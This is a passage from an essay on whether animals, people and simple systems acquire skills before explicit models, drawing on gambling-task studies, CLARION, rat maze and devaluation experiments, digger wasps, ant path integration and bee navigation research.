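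They also changed the definition of a good choice. Early in the game the $100 decks do best, and a player has only her own experience to go on. So they counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had paid that player most so far.

At every stopping point, most students could identify a good deck, and they did so more reliably than they chose one. Nearly every student who chose well could also give estimates that justified the choice. Of the two clear exceptions, one was playing more or less at random and the other had described the decks correctly in words. The detailed questions had probably not taught players the strategy, because another 20 students answered the original open questions and their overall choices did not differ significantly from the first group's.

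Maia and McClelland acknowledged that students may have worked out their estimates only when asked for them, and that the same memories could have guided both the choice and the report without one causing the other. Their experiment removes the evidence that good choices come before reportable knowledge in this game, but it doesn't show that the knowledge produces the choices. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had repeated only part of the original experiment, without measuring skin conductance or testing patients with brain damage. Other researchers later recorded both bodily responses and knowledge, and found no warning signal that distinguished the decks before players knew enough to choose well.

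People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, kept choosing from the bad decks even though some of them could correctly say which decks were bad. Explicit knowledge was evidently not enough to change their choices. Maia and McClelland suggest that these patients struggle to give up a habit that used to pay, because one of the bad decks wins $100 nine times in a row before its first loss, of $1,250. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at first, similar patients did as well as healthy players.

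### Brain activity before a change of strategy

Researchers can look for a new strategy in brain recordings without asking anyone about it. In an experiment that Nicolas Schuck and colleagues published in 2015, people in a brain scanner pressed buttons according to the position of a patch of coloured dots. After a while the colour also revealed the right answer, though nobody told them. Some people noticed and switched to using colour, and activity in their medial prefrontal cortex carried information about colour before their behaviour changed.

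*Representational changes of latent strategies in rat medial prefrontal cortex precede changes in behaviour* (Powell and Redish, 2016) reports recordings from that region while rats performed tasks that required a change of strategy. When the experimenters changed the rule for earning a reward, the pattern of activity shifted after the rats had learned of the change but before they acted differently. The shift also preceded the change in behaviour when rats switched strategy of their own accord.

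These results make it unlikely that the activity only records what the animal is already doing. Damage to this region also makes it harder for animals to change strategy, so the activity probably helps cause the switch. But it need not be an explicit model. A habit that is slowly gaining strength would also be detectable in the brain before it began to control behaviour, much as some artificial neural networks develop knowledge internally before it shows in their performance.

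### Learning from one's own skill

CLARION, a program designed by the cognitive scientist Ron Sun and colleagues, shows in detail how a system could get explicit rules out of a skill it already has. It has two levels. The lower level is a neural network that learns by reinforcement to estimate how good each action is in each situation. Its knowledge is spread across many weights, so no part of it corresponds to a single rule. The upper level holds rules that link a situation to an action.

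At first the upper level can be empty. When an action chosen by the lower level works well, CLARION stores it as a rule. It broadens the rule's conditions if the rule keeps succeeding and narrows them if it fails. Suppose a simulated vehicle crossing a minefield turns left when a mine is ahead and the ground to the left is open. If this works, CLARION might store a rule for exactly that situation and later extend it to other distances from the mine if it works there too. Both levels then contribute to the choice of action.

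CLARION forms its rules late in learning but then uses them early in each decision. Sun and colleagues use this combination to explain why people sometimes learn faster when they have to put a skill into words, and why rules can help them with a new version of a task. In the minefield task, the programme's learning resembled people's in several respects. This is only limited evidence that people learn this way, because the designers built the step from skill to rule into the programme. But CLARION does show that a late rule derived entirely from a skill can still improve that skill.

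In *Learning to be conscious*, Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues argue more broadly that the brain continually and unconsciously learns to redescribe its own activity to itself, and that conscious experience depends on this learning. In the simplest version, one network learns about the world, and a second takes the first one's internal activity as input and learns to predict and judge what the first is doing, for example whether its answer is likely to be right. They borrow Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's distinction between knowledge "in" a system and knowledge "to" the system. A link between two brain regions contains knowledge "in" the system, but the rest of the brain cannot use that knowledge until some further activity represents the link, which makes it knowledge "to" the system as well.

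Karmiloff-Smith put redescription after mastery, but Cleeremans and colleagues think the best candidates for it are representations of moderate strength. Very weak ones hardly affect behaviour, so there is little need to control them. Very strong ones, such as those behind fluent reading, can usually run without supervision. Those in between already affect what a person does but are not yet reliable, so a self-model would be most useful for them. If that is right, explicit knowledge should appear partway through learning and then fade as the skill becomes automatic, which fits the four-year-olds in the block task better than Karmiloff-Smith's account does. However, the proposal is mostly theoretical. Small networks built along these lines can reproduce cases in which people's judgements of their performance do not match the performance itself, but this doesn't show that the brain uses the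 same arrangement, let alone that the arrangement produces experience.

### Technology that nobody fully understands

A group can also acquire a skill before any of its members can explain it. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide in or out, and participants tried to arrange the weights to make the wheel roll as fast as possible. They worked in chains of five, and each person saw the previous person's last two arrangements.

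The wheels became faster along the chain, but people at the end were no better than people at the beginning at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. Copying a good wheel and making small changes was enough to produce faster wheels. Participants had ideas about how the wheel worked, so this was not blind trial and error, but the improvement did not depend on those ideas getting better.

In a second version, people could also pass on a written theory, but understanding still did not improve overall. The wheel's speed depends on how far the weights are from the centre and where the wheel's balance lies when it is released. People who inherited a theory about one of these factors tended to explore only that one and missed the other. The partial theory narrowed their behaviour, as it had for the six-year-olds with their blocks.

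Harris, Boyd and Wood (2021) studied a technology that people depend on. They asked bow-makers among the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania, how features of a bow affect the way it shoots. The bow-makers understood some of the mechanical relationships and not others. Some features of a good bow may be there because earlier makers who used them had more success. Interviews may miss practical knowledge that a maker would use at the workbench, just as open questions missed some of what the card players knew, so the bow-makers may understand somewhat more than their answers suggest.

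### Whether long-term planning is itself a social habit

Elias Schmied applies a similar idea to planning in an essay written in 2023 and published in 2026. He thinks that what we call long-term planning is a collection of separate behaviours that we learn from other people, mainly because others approve of them, without first discovering that they achieve our goals. Many people who think about AI assume instead that simple reflexes develop into rules of thumb and then into a general ability to plan, which Schmied thinks is wrong about humans.

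Schmied's example is someone who orders a cake a week before eating it. The pleasure comes too long after the order for the brain's ordinary reward learning to connect the two easily. Schmied thinks the person has picked up the habit of ordering food in advance, along with a sentence to the effect that ordered food arrives. Similarly, a teenager near the end of school starts looking at universities because that is what people do at that age. These habits look like planning because people copied successful people over thousands of years, so the patterns that survived tend to serve goals. He also argues that this explains why people are so inflexible, and why most people with a drug addiction don't make long-term plans to obtain drugs, however much they want them.

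I think he is right that culture supplies many plans ready-made, and the wheel experiment shows that useful behaviour can build up this way. But part of his evidence is that he notices no planning process when he introspects. Nisbett and Wilson's participants could not detect influences on their own judgements, so he might well have a planning process that he does not notice.

The delay between the order and the cake is also less of a problem than he suggests. A person doesn't have to learn the connection from the reward, because someone can tell her that the bakery needs a week's notice. She can then use this fact in ways nobody taught her. If her guests postpone their visit by three days, she can move the order by three days. A fixed habit would not let her do that, but even a small model of how bakeries work would. People can learn the contents of a model from others as easily as they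 learn a routine.

Schmied concedes that people can imagine how a dream job would feel and work backwards from it, and that some version of general planning gets built out of social habits. He still claims that the social story comes first and the general ability grows out of it. On that view, plans would come early in a decision even if the ability to plan came late in learning. Schmied reports no test of this claim, which would require putting people in situations for which their culture offers no ready-made plan and seeing whether they can still work out a sequence of steps.

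## Rats that know a maze before they run it well

A laboratory rat gets no plan for a maze from culture, and the experimenter knows everything the rat has had a chance to learn there. The rat can't describe what it knows, so the evidence comes from how it behaves when something changes and from recordings of its brain. Some of this is the best available evidence that a model can exist before the behaviour it supports.

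### Learning a maze without food

In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists explained maze learning by connections between stimuli and responses. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes their favourite comparison, a telephone switchboard that links incoming signals to outgoing movements. In one version of the theory, a reward strengthens whichever connections were active shortly before it. A rat that finds food at the end of a maze becomes a little more likely to repeat the turns that took it there, without needing to know the layout.

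Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published an experiment in 1930 that this account could not easily explain. They ran hungry rats through a maze once a day and counted wrong turns. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. Another group never found food and improved only slightly. A third group found no food for the first ten days and made about as many errors as the group that never found any. On day 11, these rats found food. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that from day 12 they did as well as the rats that had found food every day.

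The third group ran the maze once a day, so before the run on day 12 they had found food there only once. On the stimulus-response account, ten days without food in the maze should have left them with weak connections, and one meal should have strengthened those only a little. They should then have improved about as slowly as the first group did at the start. They improved faster than that, so they must have learned most of what they needed earlier, while wandering through the maze for no reward. Tolman called this latent learning.

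The experiment shows when the rats learned something, but doesn't establish what it was. They may have learned a sequence of turns through repetition alone, and the food may only have given them a reason to stop exploring dead ends. A stimulus-response theorist could accept the result by saying that reward affects motivation rather than learning.

*From foraging to autonoetic consciousness* (Hills and Butterfill, 2015) describes a 1949 experiment by Tolman and Henry Gleitman that is harder to explain away. Rats explored a T-shaped maze with food in a dark box at one end and a light box at the other. They then received electric shocks in a separate dark chamber. Back in the maze, they went to the light box. No rat had been shocked after turning towards the dark box, so nothing had weakened the tendency to turn that way. If the rats could not see the boxes from the junction, they must have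 known which turn led to the dark one and combined this with what they had since learned about dark places.

Tolman proposed that rats form a "cognitive map" of their surroundings. His best-known evidence is the "sunburst maze" experiment of 1946, in which he and his colleagues taught rats a roundabout route to food, then blocked it and offered a fan of new paths. They reported that the most popular path led towards the food. But Duvelle and Grieves, in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, combined the results of such experiments and found that the effect replicates poorly, with little evidence that rats take shortcuts. A rat may therefore know what leads to what without having a mental map of distances and directions. Researchers disagree for similar reasons about whether bees have such maps.

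### Food that has lost its value

Outcome devaluation tests the same kind of inference with a lever. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on the lever. They then made some rats ill after eating the lever's food and others ill after eating the free food, so that each group learned to dislike one food and illness alone could not explain a difference between them. When the rats had access to the lever again, but pressing it produced nothing, those that had gone off the lever's food pressed less than the others.

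The final step had to take place without food. If pellets had arrived, the rats could have learned from the unpleasant result to stop pressing, without needing a model.

A model-free learner, which chooses by stored values of actions, keeps a number Q for how good it is to press the lever. After each press, it moves Q a little towards the reward r that it received:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The constant α sets how fast it learns. The rats fell ill away from the lever, so Q stays high and a model-free learner should carry on pressing. A model-based learner calculates the value of pressing from two separate pieces of knowledge:

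value of pressing = P(pellet | press) × u(pellet)

Here P is the probability that a press brings a pellet, and u is the pellet's current value. If illness changes u from 1 to −1, the value of pressing becomes negative at once, even though no press has ever led to a bad pellet. Adams and Dickinson's rats behaved more like the model-based learner.

Rats' models seem to contain surprisingly little about the rats themselves. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for food pellets while hungry and were tested when less hungry. They pressed less only if they had already eaten the pellets in the less hungry state. A rat can predict what the lever will produce, but it apparently has to learn by eating that a pellet is worth less to it when it is less hungry.

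Adams later found that the effect depends on practice. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, moderately trained rats respond to devaluation, while overtrained rats keep pressing for food they no longer want. In these rats, a model controls behaviour first and habit takes over later, the opposite of what a sceptic about explicit models would expect.

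Rats may even keep their model of a maze after habit has taken over their behaviour. In 1996, Mark Packard and James McGaugh published an experiment in which rats learned to find food in one arm of a cross-shaped maze, always starting from the same place. After a week of training, the researchers started them from the opposite side, and most rats went to where the food had been. After another week, most made their usual turn, which took them to the wrong arm. But when the researchers temporarily silenced the caudate nucleus, a brain region involved in habits, the rats went to the food's location again.

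But the switch to habit often does not appear. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats still pressed less for devalued alcohol after at least 100 training sessions, although individuals varied. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many studies have found no habit even after extensive training. Factors other than the amount of practice also matter. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats responded to devaluation after one session but soon became insensitive to it when the lever's insertion signalled each trial.

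Researchers have had even less success using extra training to create habits in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts. *The evaluation of devaluation* argues that in some apparent cases of human habit, the experiment had failed to put participants off the reward, and they kept responding because they still wanted it.

These results weaken the claim that practice turns model-based choices into habits, but not the evidence for model-based control early in training, because an animal that does not form the habit is still taking the outcome of its action into account. Researchers can run the devaluation test only after a rat has learned to press the lever, so the test shows that a model guides the rat's behaviour early in learning, but not whether the rat had one before its first successful presses.

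### Animals that know the answer but respond wrongly

In latent learning, the animal has no reason to show what it knows. Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*, found that animals can also fail to show what they know when a reward is available. They taught thirsty mice to lick a tube for water after one tone and not to lick after another. Between 1,500 and 2,000 trials into training, the mice still licked after most tones of either kind. When the researchers took the tube away for a few dozen trials, the same mice licked after the rewarded tone and mostly held back after the other.

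The table shows results from partway through training. The figures for mice are the percentage of trials on which they responded, and those for rats are the percentage of a five-second period that they spent at the food cup.

| Task | Reward available: right cue | Reward available: wrong cue | No reward available: right cue | No reward available: wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice licking | 96 | 81 | 93 | 19 |
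| Mice pressing a lever | 95 | 80 | 87 | 38 |
| Rats visiting a food cup | 61 | 50 | 70 | 31 |

In the lever version, the water tube appeared only briefly to deliver the reward, so seeing it did not prompt the mice to press. Two ferrets on a similar task also did much better without reward.

Kuchibhotla and colleagues followed seven mice throughout training. The mice became experts after an average of 1,765 trials when judged by the trials without water, and 4,728 when judged by the trials with water. The slowest mouse needed 8,838 trials to perform expertly with water, but no mouse needed more than 2,332 without it. Quick and slow mice therefore differed mostly in how soon they used their knowledge, not in how soon they acquired it.

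Some of the mistakes may have been sensible, because licking after every tone earned the most water early in training. In a follow-up, *Rapid emergence of latent knowledge in the sensory cortex drives learning*, Drieu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tracked individual neurons while mice learned a similar task. According to OneNeuro Initiative's *Brain imaging reveals surprises about learning* (2025), the recordings suggest that some errors are deliberate tests by mice that have already learned the rule.

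People also do better on such a task when the reward is removed, but *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* attributes this to a weaker general urge to respond, rather than to hidden knowledge being revealed. A weaker urge can't fully explain the mice's improvement. A mouse that couldn't tell the tones apart would have licked less after both, but these mice kept licking after the right one.

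However, the mice's knowledge need not have been a world model. Kuchibhotla and colleagues reproduced their results with a simulated network that stores how good each response is after each tone. Reward trains these values, while a separate setting controls how strongly the network inhibits responses and differs between trials with and without reward. The network does not predict what will happen next. So an animal can know a task much better than it performs it, and that knowledge can still be model-free.

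### Looking ahead at a junction

Rats often pause at a junction in a maze and look first one way and then the other. Psychologists in the 1930s called this vicarious trial and error, and noticed that rats that did it more tended to perform better afterwards. The hippocampus, a brain structure that is important for memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which is most active when the animal is in a particular spot. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from these cells and reported that when a rat paused at a choice point, place cells for locations ahead of it became active in order, as if the rat were moving down the path.

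According to Hills and Butterfill, these sweeps follow one route at a time and end with activity in brain areas that respond to reward. They are most frequent when a rat has little experience of a choice, and become rarer as it comes to favour one option. If the sweeps help the rat to choose, then it has something like Craik's small-scale model, which it can use to try out an action before taking it. This would also fit the devaluation results, since the rat would rely on simulation early in learning and on habit later. But the recordings alone cannot show that the rat uses the sweeps to choose.

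### Replay that does not predict the choice

Place cells also reactivate whole routes in bursts that last a fraction of a second, often while a rat rests or eats. Researchers call this replay. Some of it looks like planning. Rats sometimes replay the path they are about to take, and they can replay shortcuts they have never taken between familiar places.

In *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice* (2021), Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues tested the planning idea with a maze in which old goals and future choices were usually different places. Four rats chose among eight arms, only one of which gave a large reward. After a rat collected 4 to 15 rewards there, the goal moved without warning and the rat had to search for it. Before each choice, the rat had to hold its nose in a port for 2 to 20 seconds, which gave it time to plan.

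Replay before the choice favoured the previous goal arm, which accounted for about 20% of the replays of distant places during searches, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance. Rats replayed the arm they were about to choose less than once per trial on average, and only some replayed it more than expected by chance. Two rats replayed their coming choice more often before errors than before correct choices. A statistical model that used replay content to predict whether a rat would choose correctly did little or no better than guessing.

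Gillespie and colleagues concluded that replay helps to preserve memories of places that have been rewarding or that the animal has not visited lately. They explained the signs of planning in earlier experiments by noting that the path ahead usually led to a place where the rat had often found food. In their own maze, all the rats replayed the current goal more than usual only after they had been rewarded there at least five times, although they were already returning to it reliably before then.

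This is good evidence that rats don't generally choose by replaying their options, but weaker evidence that they don't plan at all. The rats were already well trained, and sweeps at junctions become rarer with experience. Gillespie and colleagues also studied replay, not sweeps. They looked at bursts that accompany fast ripples in the hippocampus, which occurred mainly while the rats were eating, whereas sweeps occur while a rat is alert and looking around.

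Replay may also serve more than one purpose. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful. After learning the result, they replayed paths they had recently visited less often. Even replay that only preserves memories could help a later choice, because a rat has to remember a maze to plan a route through it.

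### A map that develops along with the skill

Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025), in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, recorded thousands of neurons in each of 11 mice over days or weeks and found that the hippocampal map formed gradually. If rats can learn a maze before they show it, we might expect the map to be finished while performance is still poor. The mice ran on a treadmill through a virtual corridor, where a pattern on the wall showed whether water would be available at a near or a far location. The two versions of the corridor otherwise looked the same, so a mouse had to remember which one it was in.

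By the second session, many cells responded to particular positions, but most responded similarly in both versions. Over the following sessions, activity in the identical stretches became increasingly different, until the hippocampus had nearly separate codes for "heading for near water" and "heading for far water". Meanwhile, the mice went from licking everywhere to licking at both water locations, and eventually only at the correct one. A rough map of positions therefore formed early, but the distinctions that mattered most for the task developed alongside the behaviour.

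The skill may not have required the separate codes. Several artificial networks learned to predict the next sight in the corridor accurately without separating the two versions in this way. The closest match to the mice was a program that infers hidden states to predict the next sight, and it went through the same stages in the same order. It received no reward for good choices, so a map of this kind can in principle come from prediction alone, as latent learning would require.

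Once the map existed, it seemed to help. Three mice needed an average of 483 trials to master the original wall patterns, but only 147 to master each new pair. Their hippocampal activity stayed largely the same except where the patterns appeared, which suggests that they linked the new patterns to the existing map. But they might have been faster simply because they were used to the procedure. When the researchers lengthened the corridor, trained mice tended to lick near the water's usual position, before they reached the visual cue that marked its new one. This mistake is more telling, because the mice were evidently relying on a learned expectation as well as on what they could see.

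### Telling an imagined route from a real one

The psychologist Thomas Hills and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill argue that an animal that tries out routes in its head needs some representation of itself. They begin with what they call the naive inhibition model, in which the animal stops its muscles from moving but otherwise runs through an action as usual, using memories in place of its senses. Such an animal would learn from imagined events as if they had happened. A rat that imagined eating all the strawberries at the end of the left-hand path would then believe that the strawberries were gone.

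To avoid this, the animal has to treat simulated events differently from real ones. Hills and Butterfill suggest that it makes a separate copy of its current state, runs the simulation on the copy, and takes back only some of the results. It keeps the information that the left-hand path leads to strawberries but discards the information that it has eaten them. They call each imagined sequence a "q-self" and the point of view that the animal treats as its actual one the "p-self", or primal self. In this account, the self-model arises together with planning and has a function from the start.

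Replay presents a similar problem even if it has nothing to do with planning. Gillespie's rats often replayed an old goal arm, but this made them neither more nor less likely to go there next. Their brains apparently did not treat the replay as a new visit that ended in food. Hills and Butterfill say an animal needs this kind of separation between replayed and real visits, although a brain might achieve it just by learning differently while the animal rests.

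For the same reason, it is debatable whether the p-self should be called a self. A chess program that tries out moves on a copy of the board also keeps the real position separate, and few people would say that it represents itself. Hills and Butterfill would not regard this as an objection, since they count any system that makes the distinction, by whatever mechanism, as long as it explores by simulating its own actions. They accept that a robot could qualify. Their conclusion is therefore partly a matter of definition. They claim only a precursor of self-awareness, which lasts as long as the simulation does and need not give the animal any idea that it has a life. The university's press release, *Self-awareness not unique to mankind* (2015), went further and said that any animal that can simulate its environment must have a form of self-awareness.

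### Whether a rat's models are explicit

Rats cannot report their models in words, so none of these models is explicit in the stronger sense. To be explicit in the weaker sense, a model must be a separate item that the animal can consult for several purposes. A rat's knowledge of what a lever produces comes close to this. The rat learns it while the food is good and later uses it to avoid working for food that has become bad. Another plausible case is the mice that kept their map of the corridor and learned new signs for it. A stored value for each response would explain what the mice did when they knew which tone meant water, so they are not a plausible case.

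Tolman may not have had such an item in mind. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that readers distort Tolman's famous paper when they treat it as an early work of the cognitive psychology that came later. The devaluation results do not depend on how we read him, because a rat must somehow keep what the lever does separate from what the food is worth to change one without the other.

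The primal self is less explicit than either the lever knowledge or the map. In Hills and Butterfill's account, its only function is to keep imagined events apart from real ones, and there is no evidence that a rat can use it for anything else.

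## Whether insects and simple robots need a map

A rat's response to devalued food is hard to explain without some kind of model, but some impressive insect behaviour may not require one. A honeybee, with about a million neurons, can find its way home across several fields, and engineers have built robots with far simpler control systems that can get around a room. If reflexes and a few stored numbers can produce such behaviour, skilful navigation alone is poor evidence of a map.

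### The wasp that checks its burrow

A female digger wasp paralyses a cricket and brings it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside for a moment, comes out and drags it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again. As philosophers and cognitive scientists usually tell it, one wasp did this forty times without ever pulling the cricket straight in. Her routine seems to be a chain of reflexes in which each step triggers the next, though it first looked like prudence.

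Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced this anecdote to its source. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also tested another colony of the same species, where the wasps stopped repeating the routine after a few attempts. Most later writers took the story from a 1963 book by Dean Wooldridge, an engineer. Wooldridge left out an American wasp that also stopped repeating the routine, although his likely source described it in the same paragraph as the anecdote.

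Keijzer also collected later tests by George and Elizabeth Peckham, Gerard Baerends, Walter Teschner and Jane Brockmann.

| Observer | How often the wasps repeated the visit |
|---|---|
| Fabre, first colony | 40 times, without change |
| Fabre, second colony | 2 or 3 times in the first wasp, then she dragged the cricket in |
| The Peckhams | 4, 4 and 7 times on three different days, in one wasp |
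| Baerends | Up to 20 times |
| Teschner | At most 3 or 4 times in one species, up to 20 in another |
| Brockmann | 12 of 31 wasps repeated it all 15 times, and 10 broke out |

The repetition may also be useful. Some wasps use the trip inside to turn round so they can pull the prey in after them. Another check might also reveal a parasite that has entered since the last visit. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey each time helps stop it getting stuck in the tunnel.

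So the wasps are less rigid than the story suggests, but they don't need an explicit model to break out of the loop. If each repetition slightly weakened the urge to go inside, a wasp would eventually drag the cricket straight in without knowing that the check had become unnecessary.

Another part of Baerends's study gives a better reason to credit wasps with a model. One species looks after several nests at once and inspects each before bringing it more caterpillars. Baerends and his wife replaced some nests with plaster ones whose contents they could change. They found that a single inspection affected how much food the wasp brought for the rest of that day and even the next. She was acting on a stored record of something she could no longer see. The record existed before the behaviour and helped to control it, although Keijzer describes only one use for it, deciding how much food to bring.

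Bumblebees may be more flexible still. Garcia de Jesús (2026) reports in *Bumblebees can solve problems on their own* that untrained bees can work out how to use a ball as a step to reach sugar in a flower above them. A fixed chain of reflexes seems unlikely to include this, though a bee might climb onto a ball while exploring and find the sugar by luck.

### An ant's running total

Desert ants wander far across open ground in search of food, then head straight back to a small hole they cannot see. They do this by path integration, keeping a running sum of the directions and distances they have walked. *Estimation of homing distance in desert ants* describes how the ant gets its direction from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and its distance from its strides.

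Suppose an ant walks 50 metres east, 40 metres north and then 20 metres west, where it finds a crumb. To head straight home, it only needs to have kept two totals: how far east it is from the nest (30 metres) and how far north (40 metres).

| Stretch of the walk | Total east (m) | Total north (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m east | 50 | 0 |
| 40 m north | 50 | 40 |
| 20 m west | 30 | 40 |

For a stretch of length d at an angle θ clockwise from north, the ant would add d sin θ to the first total and d cos θ to the second. To get home, it reverses both totals and heads for a point 30 metres west and 40 metres south. The straight route is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres, although the ant walked 110 metres to reach the crumb. It can forget each stretch after adding it to the totals, and it never needs to know what lies between the crumb and the nest.

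In *The Ant Odometer*, Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006) changed the length of desert ants' legs to test whether the ants measure distance by their strides. *Stride integration in desert ants* describes how experimenters put some ants on stilts and cut the legs of others down to stumps just before the ants walked home from a feeder. According to Sohn's *Ants on Stilts*, normal ants began to look for the nest after about 10 metres, ants on stumps after 6, and ants on stilts after 15. The altered ants seem to have taken roughly the right number of strides, but the strides were the wrong length.

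The ants allow for some changes in their stride, such as those caused by walking faster or carrying a load, but evidently they did not allow for the stilts. Sohn adds that after a few days with their new legs the ants judged distances correctly again. They may have adjusted their measure of a stride, but they didn't have to, because an ant that wears stilts in both directions makes the same error going out as coming back, and the two errors cancel.

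The ant's navigation therefore depends on the length of its own legs, but this self-model is implicit. There is no sign that the ant can consult it or notice that it has become wrong. The ant's running total is closer to an explicit model because it is a separate quantity that tracks the ant's position relative to the nest. The main issue in a long dispute about bees is whether an insect can use such quantities for more than the trip home.

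### Whether bees have a map

In 1986, James Gould reported that honeybees took shortcuts they had never flown between two feeding sites, which suggested that they had a map. Duvelle and Grieves note that several later studies could not reproduce this unless prominent landmarks at one site were visible from the other, in which case the bees could have flown towards the landmarks without using a map.

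*Honey bees navigate according to a map-like spatial memory* (Menzel, Greggers and colleagues, 2005) offers better evidence, because the researchers tracked whole flights by radar. They caught bees leaving the hive or a feeder and released them somewhere unexpected. The bees first flew the course they would have flown if nobody had moved them. They then searched slowly, turning often, and finally flew fast and straight to the hive, or to the feeder and then the hive. These last flights began at places all around the hive, many of them too far away for the bees to see it. Menzel and colleagues concluded that bees can set a course from anywhere in familiar territory and can choose between at least two goals. They regard these abilities as the two essential criteria for a map-like memory.

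In *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, Cruse and Wehner (2011) built a simulated insect that does much the same without such a map. It has a path integrator and, for each food site, a stored vector made up of the integrator's two totals when the insect arrived there. It also has landmark memories, each of which supplies a direction when the insect sees that landmark. "Motivation units" determine whether the insect is going out or coming home, and to which food site, and they switch on only the relevant memories. The active memories compete and the winner sets the direction, but no memory has access to the contents of another.

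This insect can still take a shortcut it has never travelled. Say food A is 30 metres east and 40 metres north of the nest, and food B is 60 metres due east. The insect goes to A and finds nothing, so its motivation switches to B. It then walks until its running total matches the vector for B. The total is (30, 40) and has to become (60, 0), so the insect walks 30 metres east and 40 metres south to B. It never compares its memory of A with its memory of B. It gets home the same way, by walking until the total is (0, 0).

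The simulated insect also behaves like most of Menzel's displaced bees. It flies its original course, searches at random, and heads for the hive when it comes across a landmark it associates with a homeward direction. The bees that went to the feeder first are harder to explain. Cruse and Wehner had to assume that the urges to go out and to go home alternated, and they admitted they didn't know why this would happen in some bees and not others.

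They proposed calling a memory a cognitive map only if the animal can use its parts outside the context in which it learned them, which is close to the weaker sense of "explicit". They also described an experiment that would separate the two accounts. The experimenter catches the animal as it leaves the nest, when its running total is zero, and releases it at A with no food there. An animal without a map will set off 60 metres east, as if it were still at the nest, and miss B by 50 metres. An animal with a map can recognise A, work out the way to B, and go there.

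Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*. A forager that has found food performs a waggle dance in the hive, from which other bees learn how far and in what direction to fly. Wang and colleagues caught bees that had followed a dance for a feeder 384 metres away, before they could fly there, and released each at one of five distant sites. None of the bees had ever found food at the feeder's location, so they should have had no landmark memories pointing to it.

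The bees first flew in roughly the direction the dance had indicated, which took many of them the wrong way. But while searching afterwards, more than half the bees in each displaced group made at least one clear run towards the feeder's true location, as did 82% of the bees released at the hive. Two other groups came from a distant hive and didn't know the area. In one, 38% made such a run, and in the other none did.

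The simulated insect of 2011 has no obvious way to do this. The evidence is not perfect. Bees that could not have located the place still made 38% of their runs towards it, so some of the other bees' runs were probably chance too. The bees that came nearest to the feeder had also started east of it, and the hive lay to the west, so a bee drifting homewards would tend to approach the feeder as well. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving the final flights home out of their analysis, and the bees released on the other side also made runs towards the feeder. On balance, the result suggests that bees can combine what a dance tells them with what they already know about the landscape.

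A second experiment by the same group is less convincing. In Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025), *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures*, the dancers had reached their feeder by flying north along a gravel road. The experimenters took bees that had followed these dances and released them at the hive, on a similar road, or on grassland 185 metres from that road. Bees released on the similar road searched along it, while those released on the grass mostly searched near their release point. Wang and colleagues argue that the bees expected to see a road because they knew what lay in the direction the dance indicated.

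Bees might simply like following roads. As a control, the researchers looked again at bees whose dancers had flown over grass. These bees did not follow another road when released on it, but when released at the same place as the bees in the main experiment, they searched partly along the road there. Even if the bees expected a road, they might have learned only that flying north from the hive leads over one. That would be a prediction about the world, and so a small world model, but not a map for planning a route from anywhere.

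Other recent work supports parts of both positions. In *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, bees had to leave the hive through a tunnel that took them off course. As they came out, they turned at once towards where the food should have been, with no landmark to guide them. Bees can therefore begin a shortcut from path integration alone, as Cruse and Wehner had argued. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that walking bumblebees store several vectors in long-term memory and can recall them at a familiar place to get home. They think an insect could build a map from such memories.

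*Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* points out that nobody has found cells in an insect brain comparable to a rat's place cells. An insect might still store a map in some other way. Proposals for what such a map looks like have also become more varied. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest a geometric map with coordinates for every place. Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, describes a network of remembered views, each tied to compass directions, which is closer to a collection of landmark memories than to a street plan.

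Bees may seldom need a map, even if they have one. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Track Bees in 3D and Discover Remarkable Secret Navigation Skills* describes how researchers in Freiburg used a drone to record 255 flights between a hive and a food source about 120 metres away. Each bee had its own route and often repeated it to within a few centimetres. The flights varied least near a tree and most over a uniform cornfield, so the bees were probably steering by what they could see. The strongest evidence for a map comes from experiments in which researchers move bees to a different place before releasing them.

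### Robots with no central model

Some robots navigate in a similar way. In *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, published in 2026, a robot uses path integration to learn the direction and distance home for each view. It can later get home using the view alone. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued for this general approach decades earlier, and for much more than navigation.

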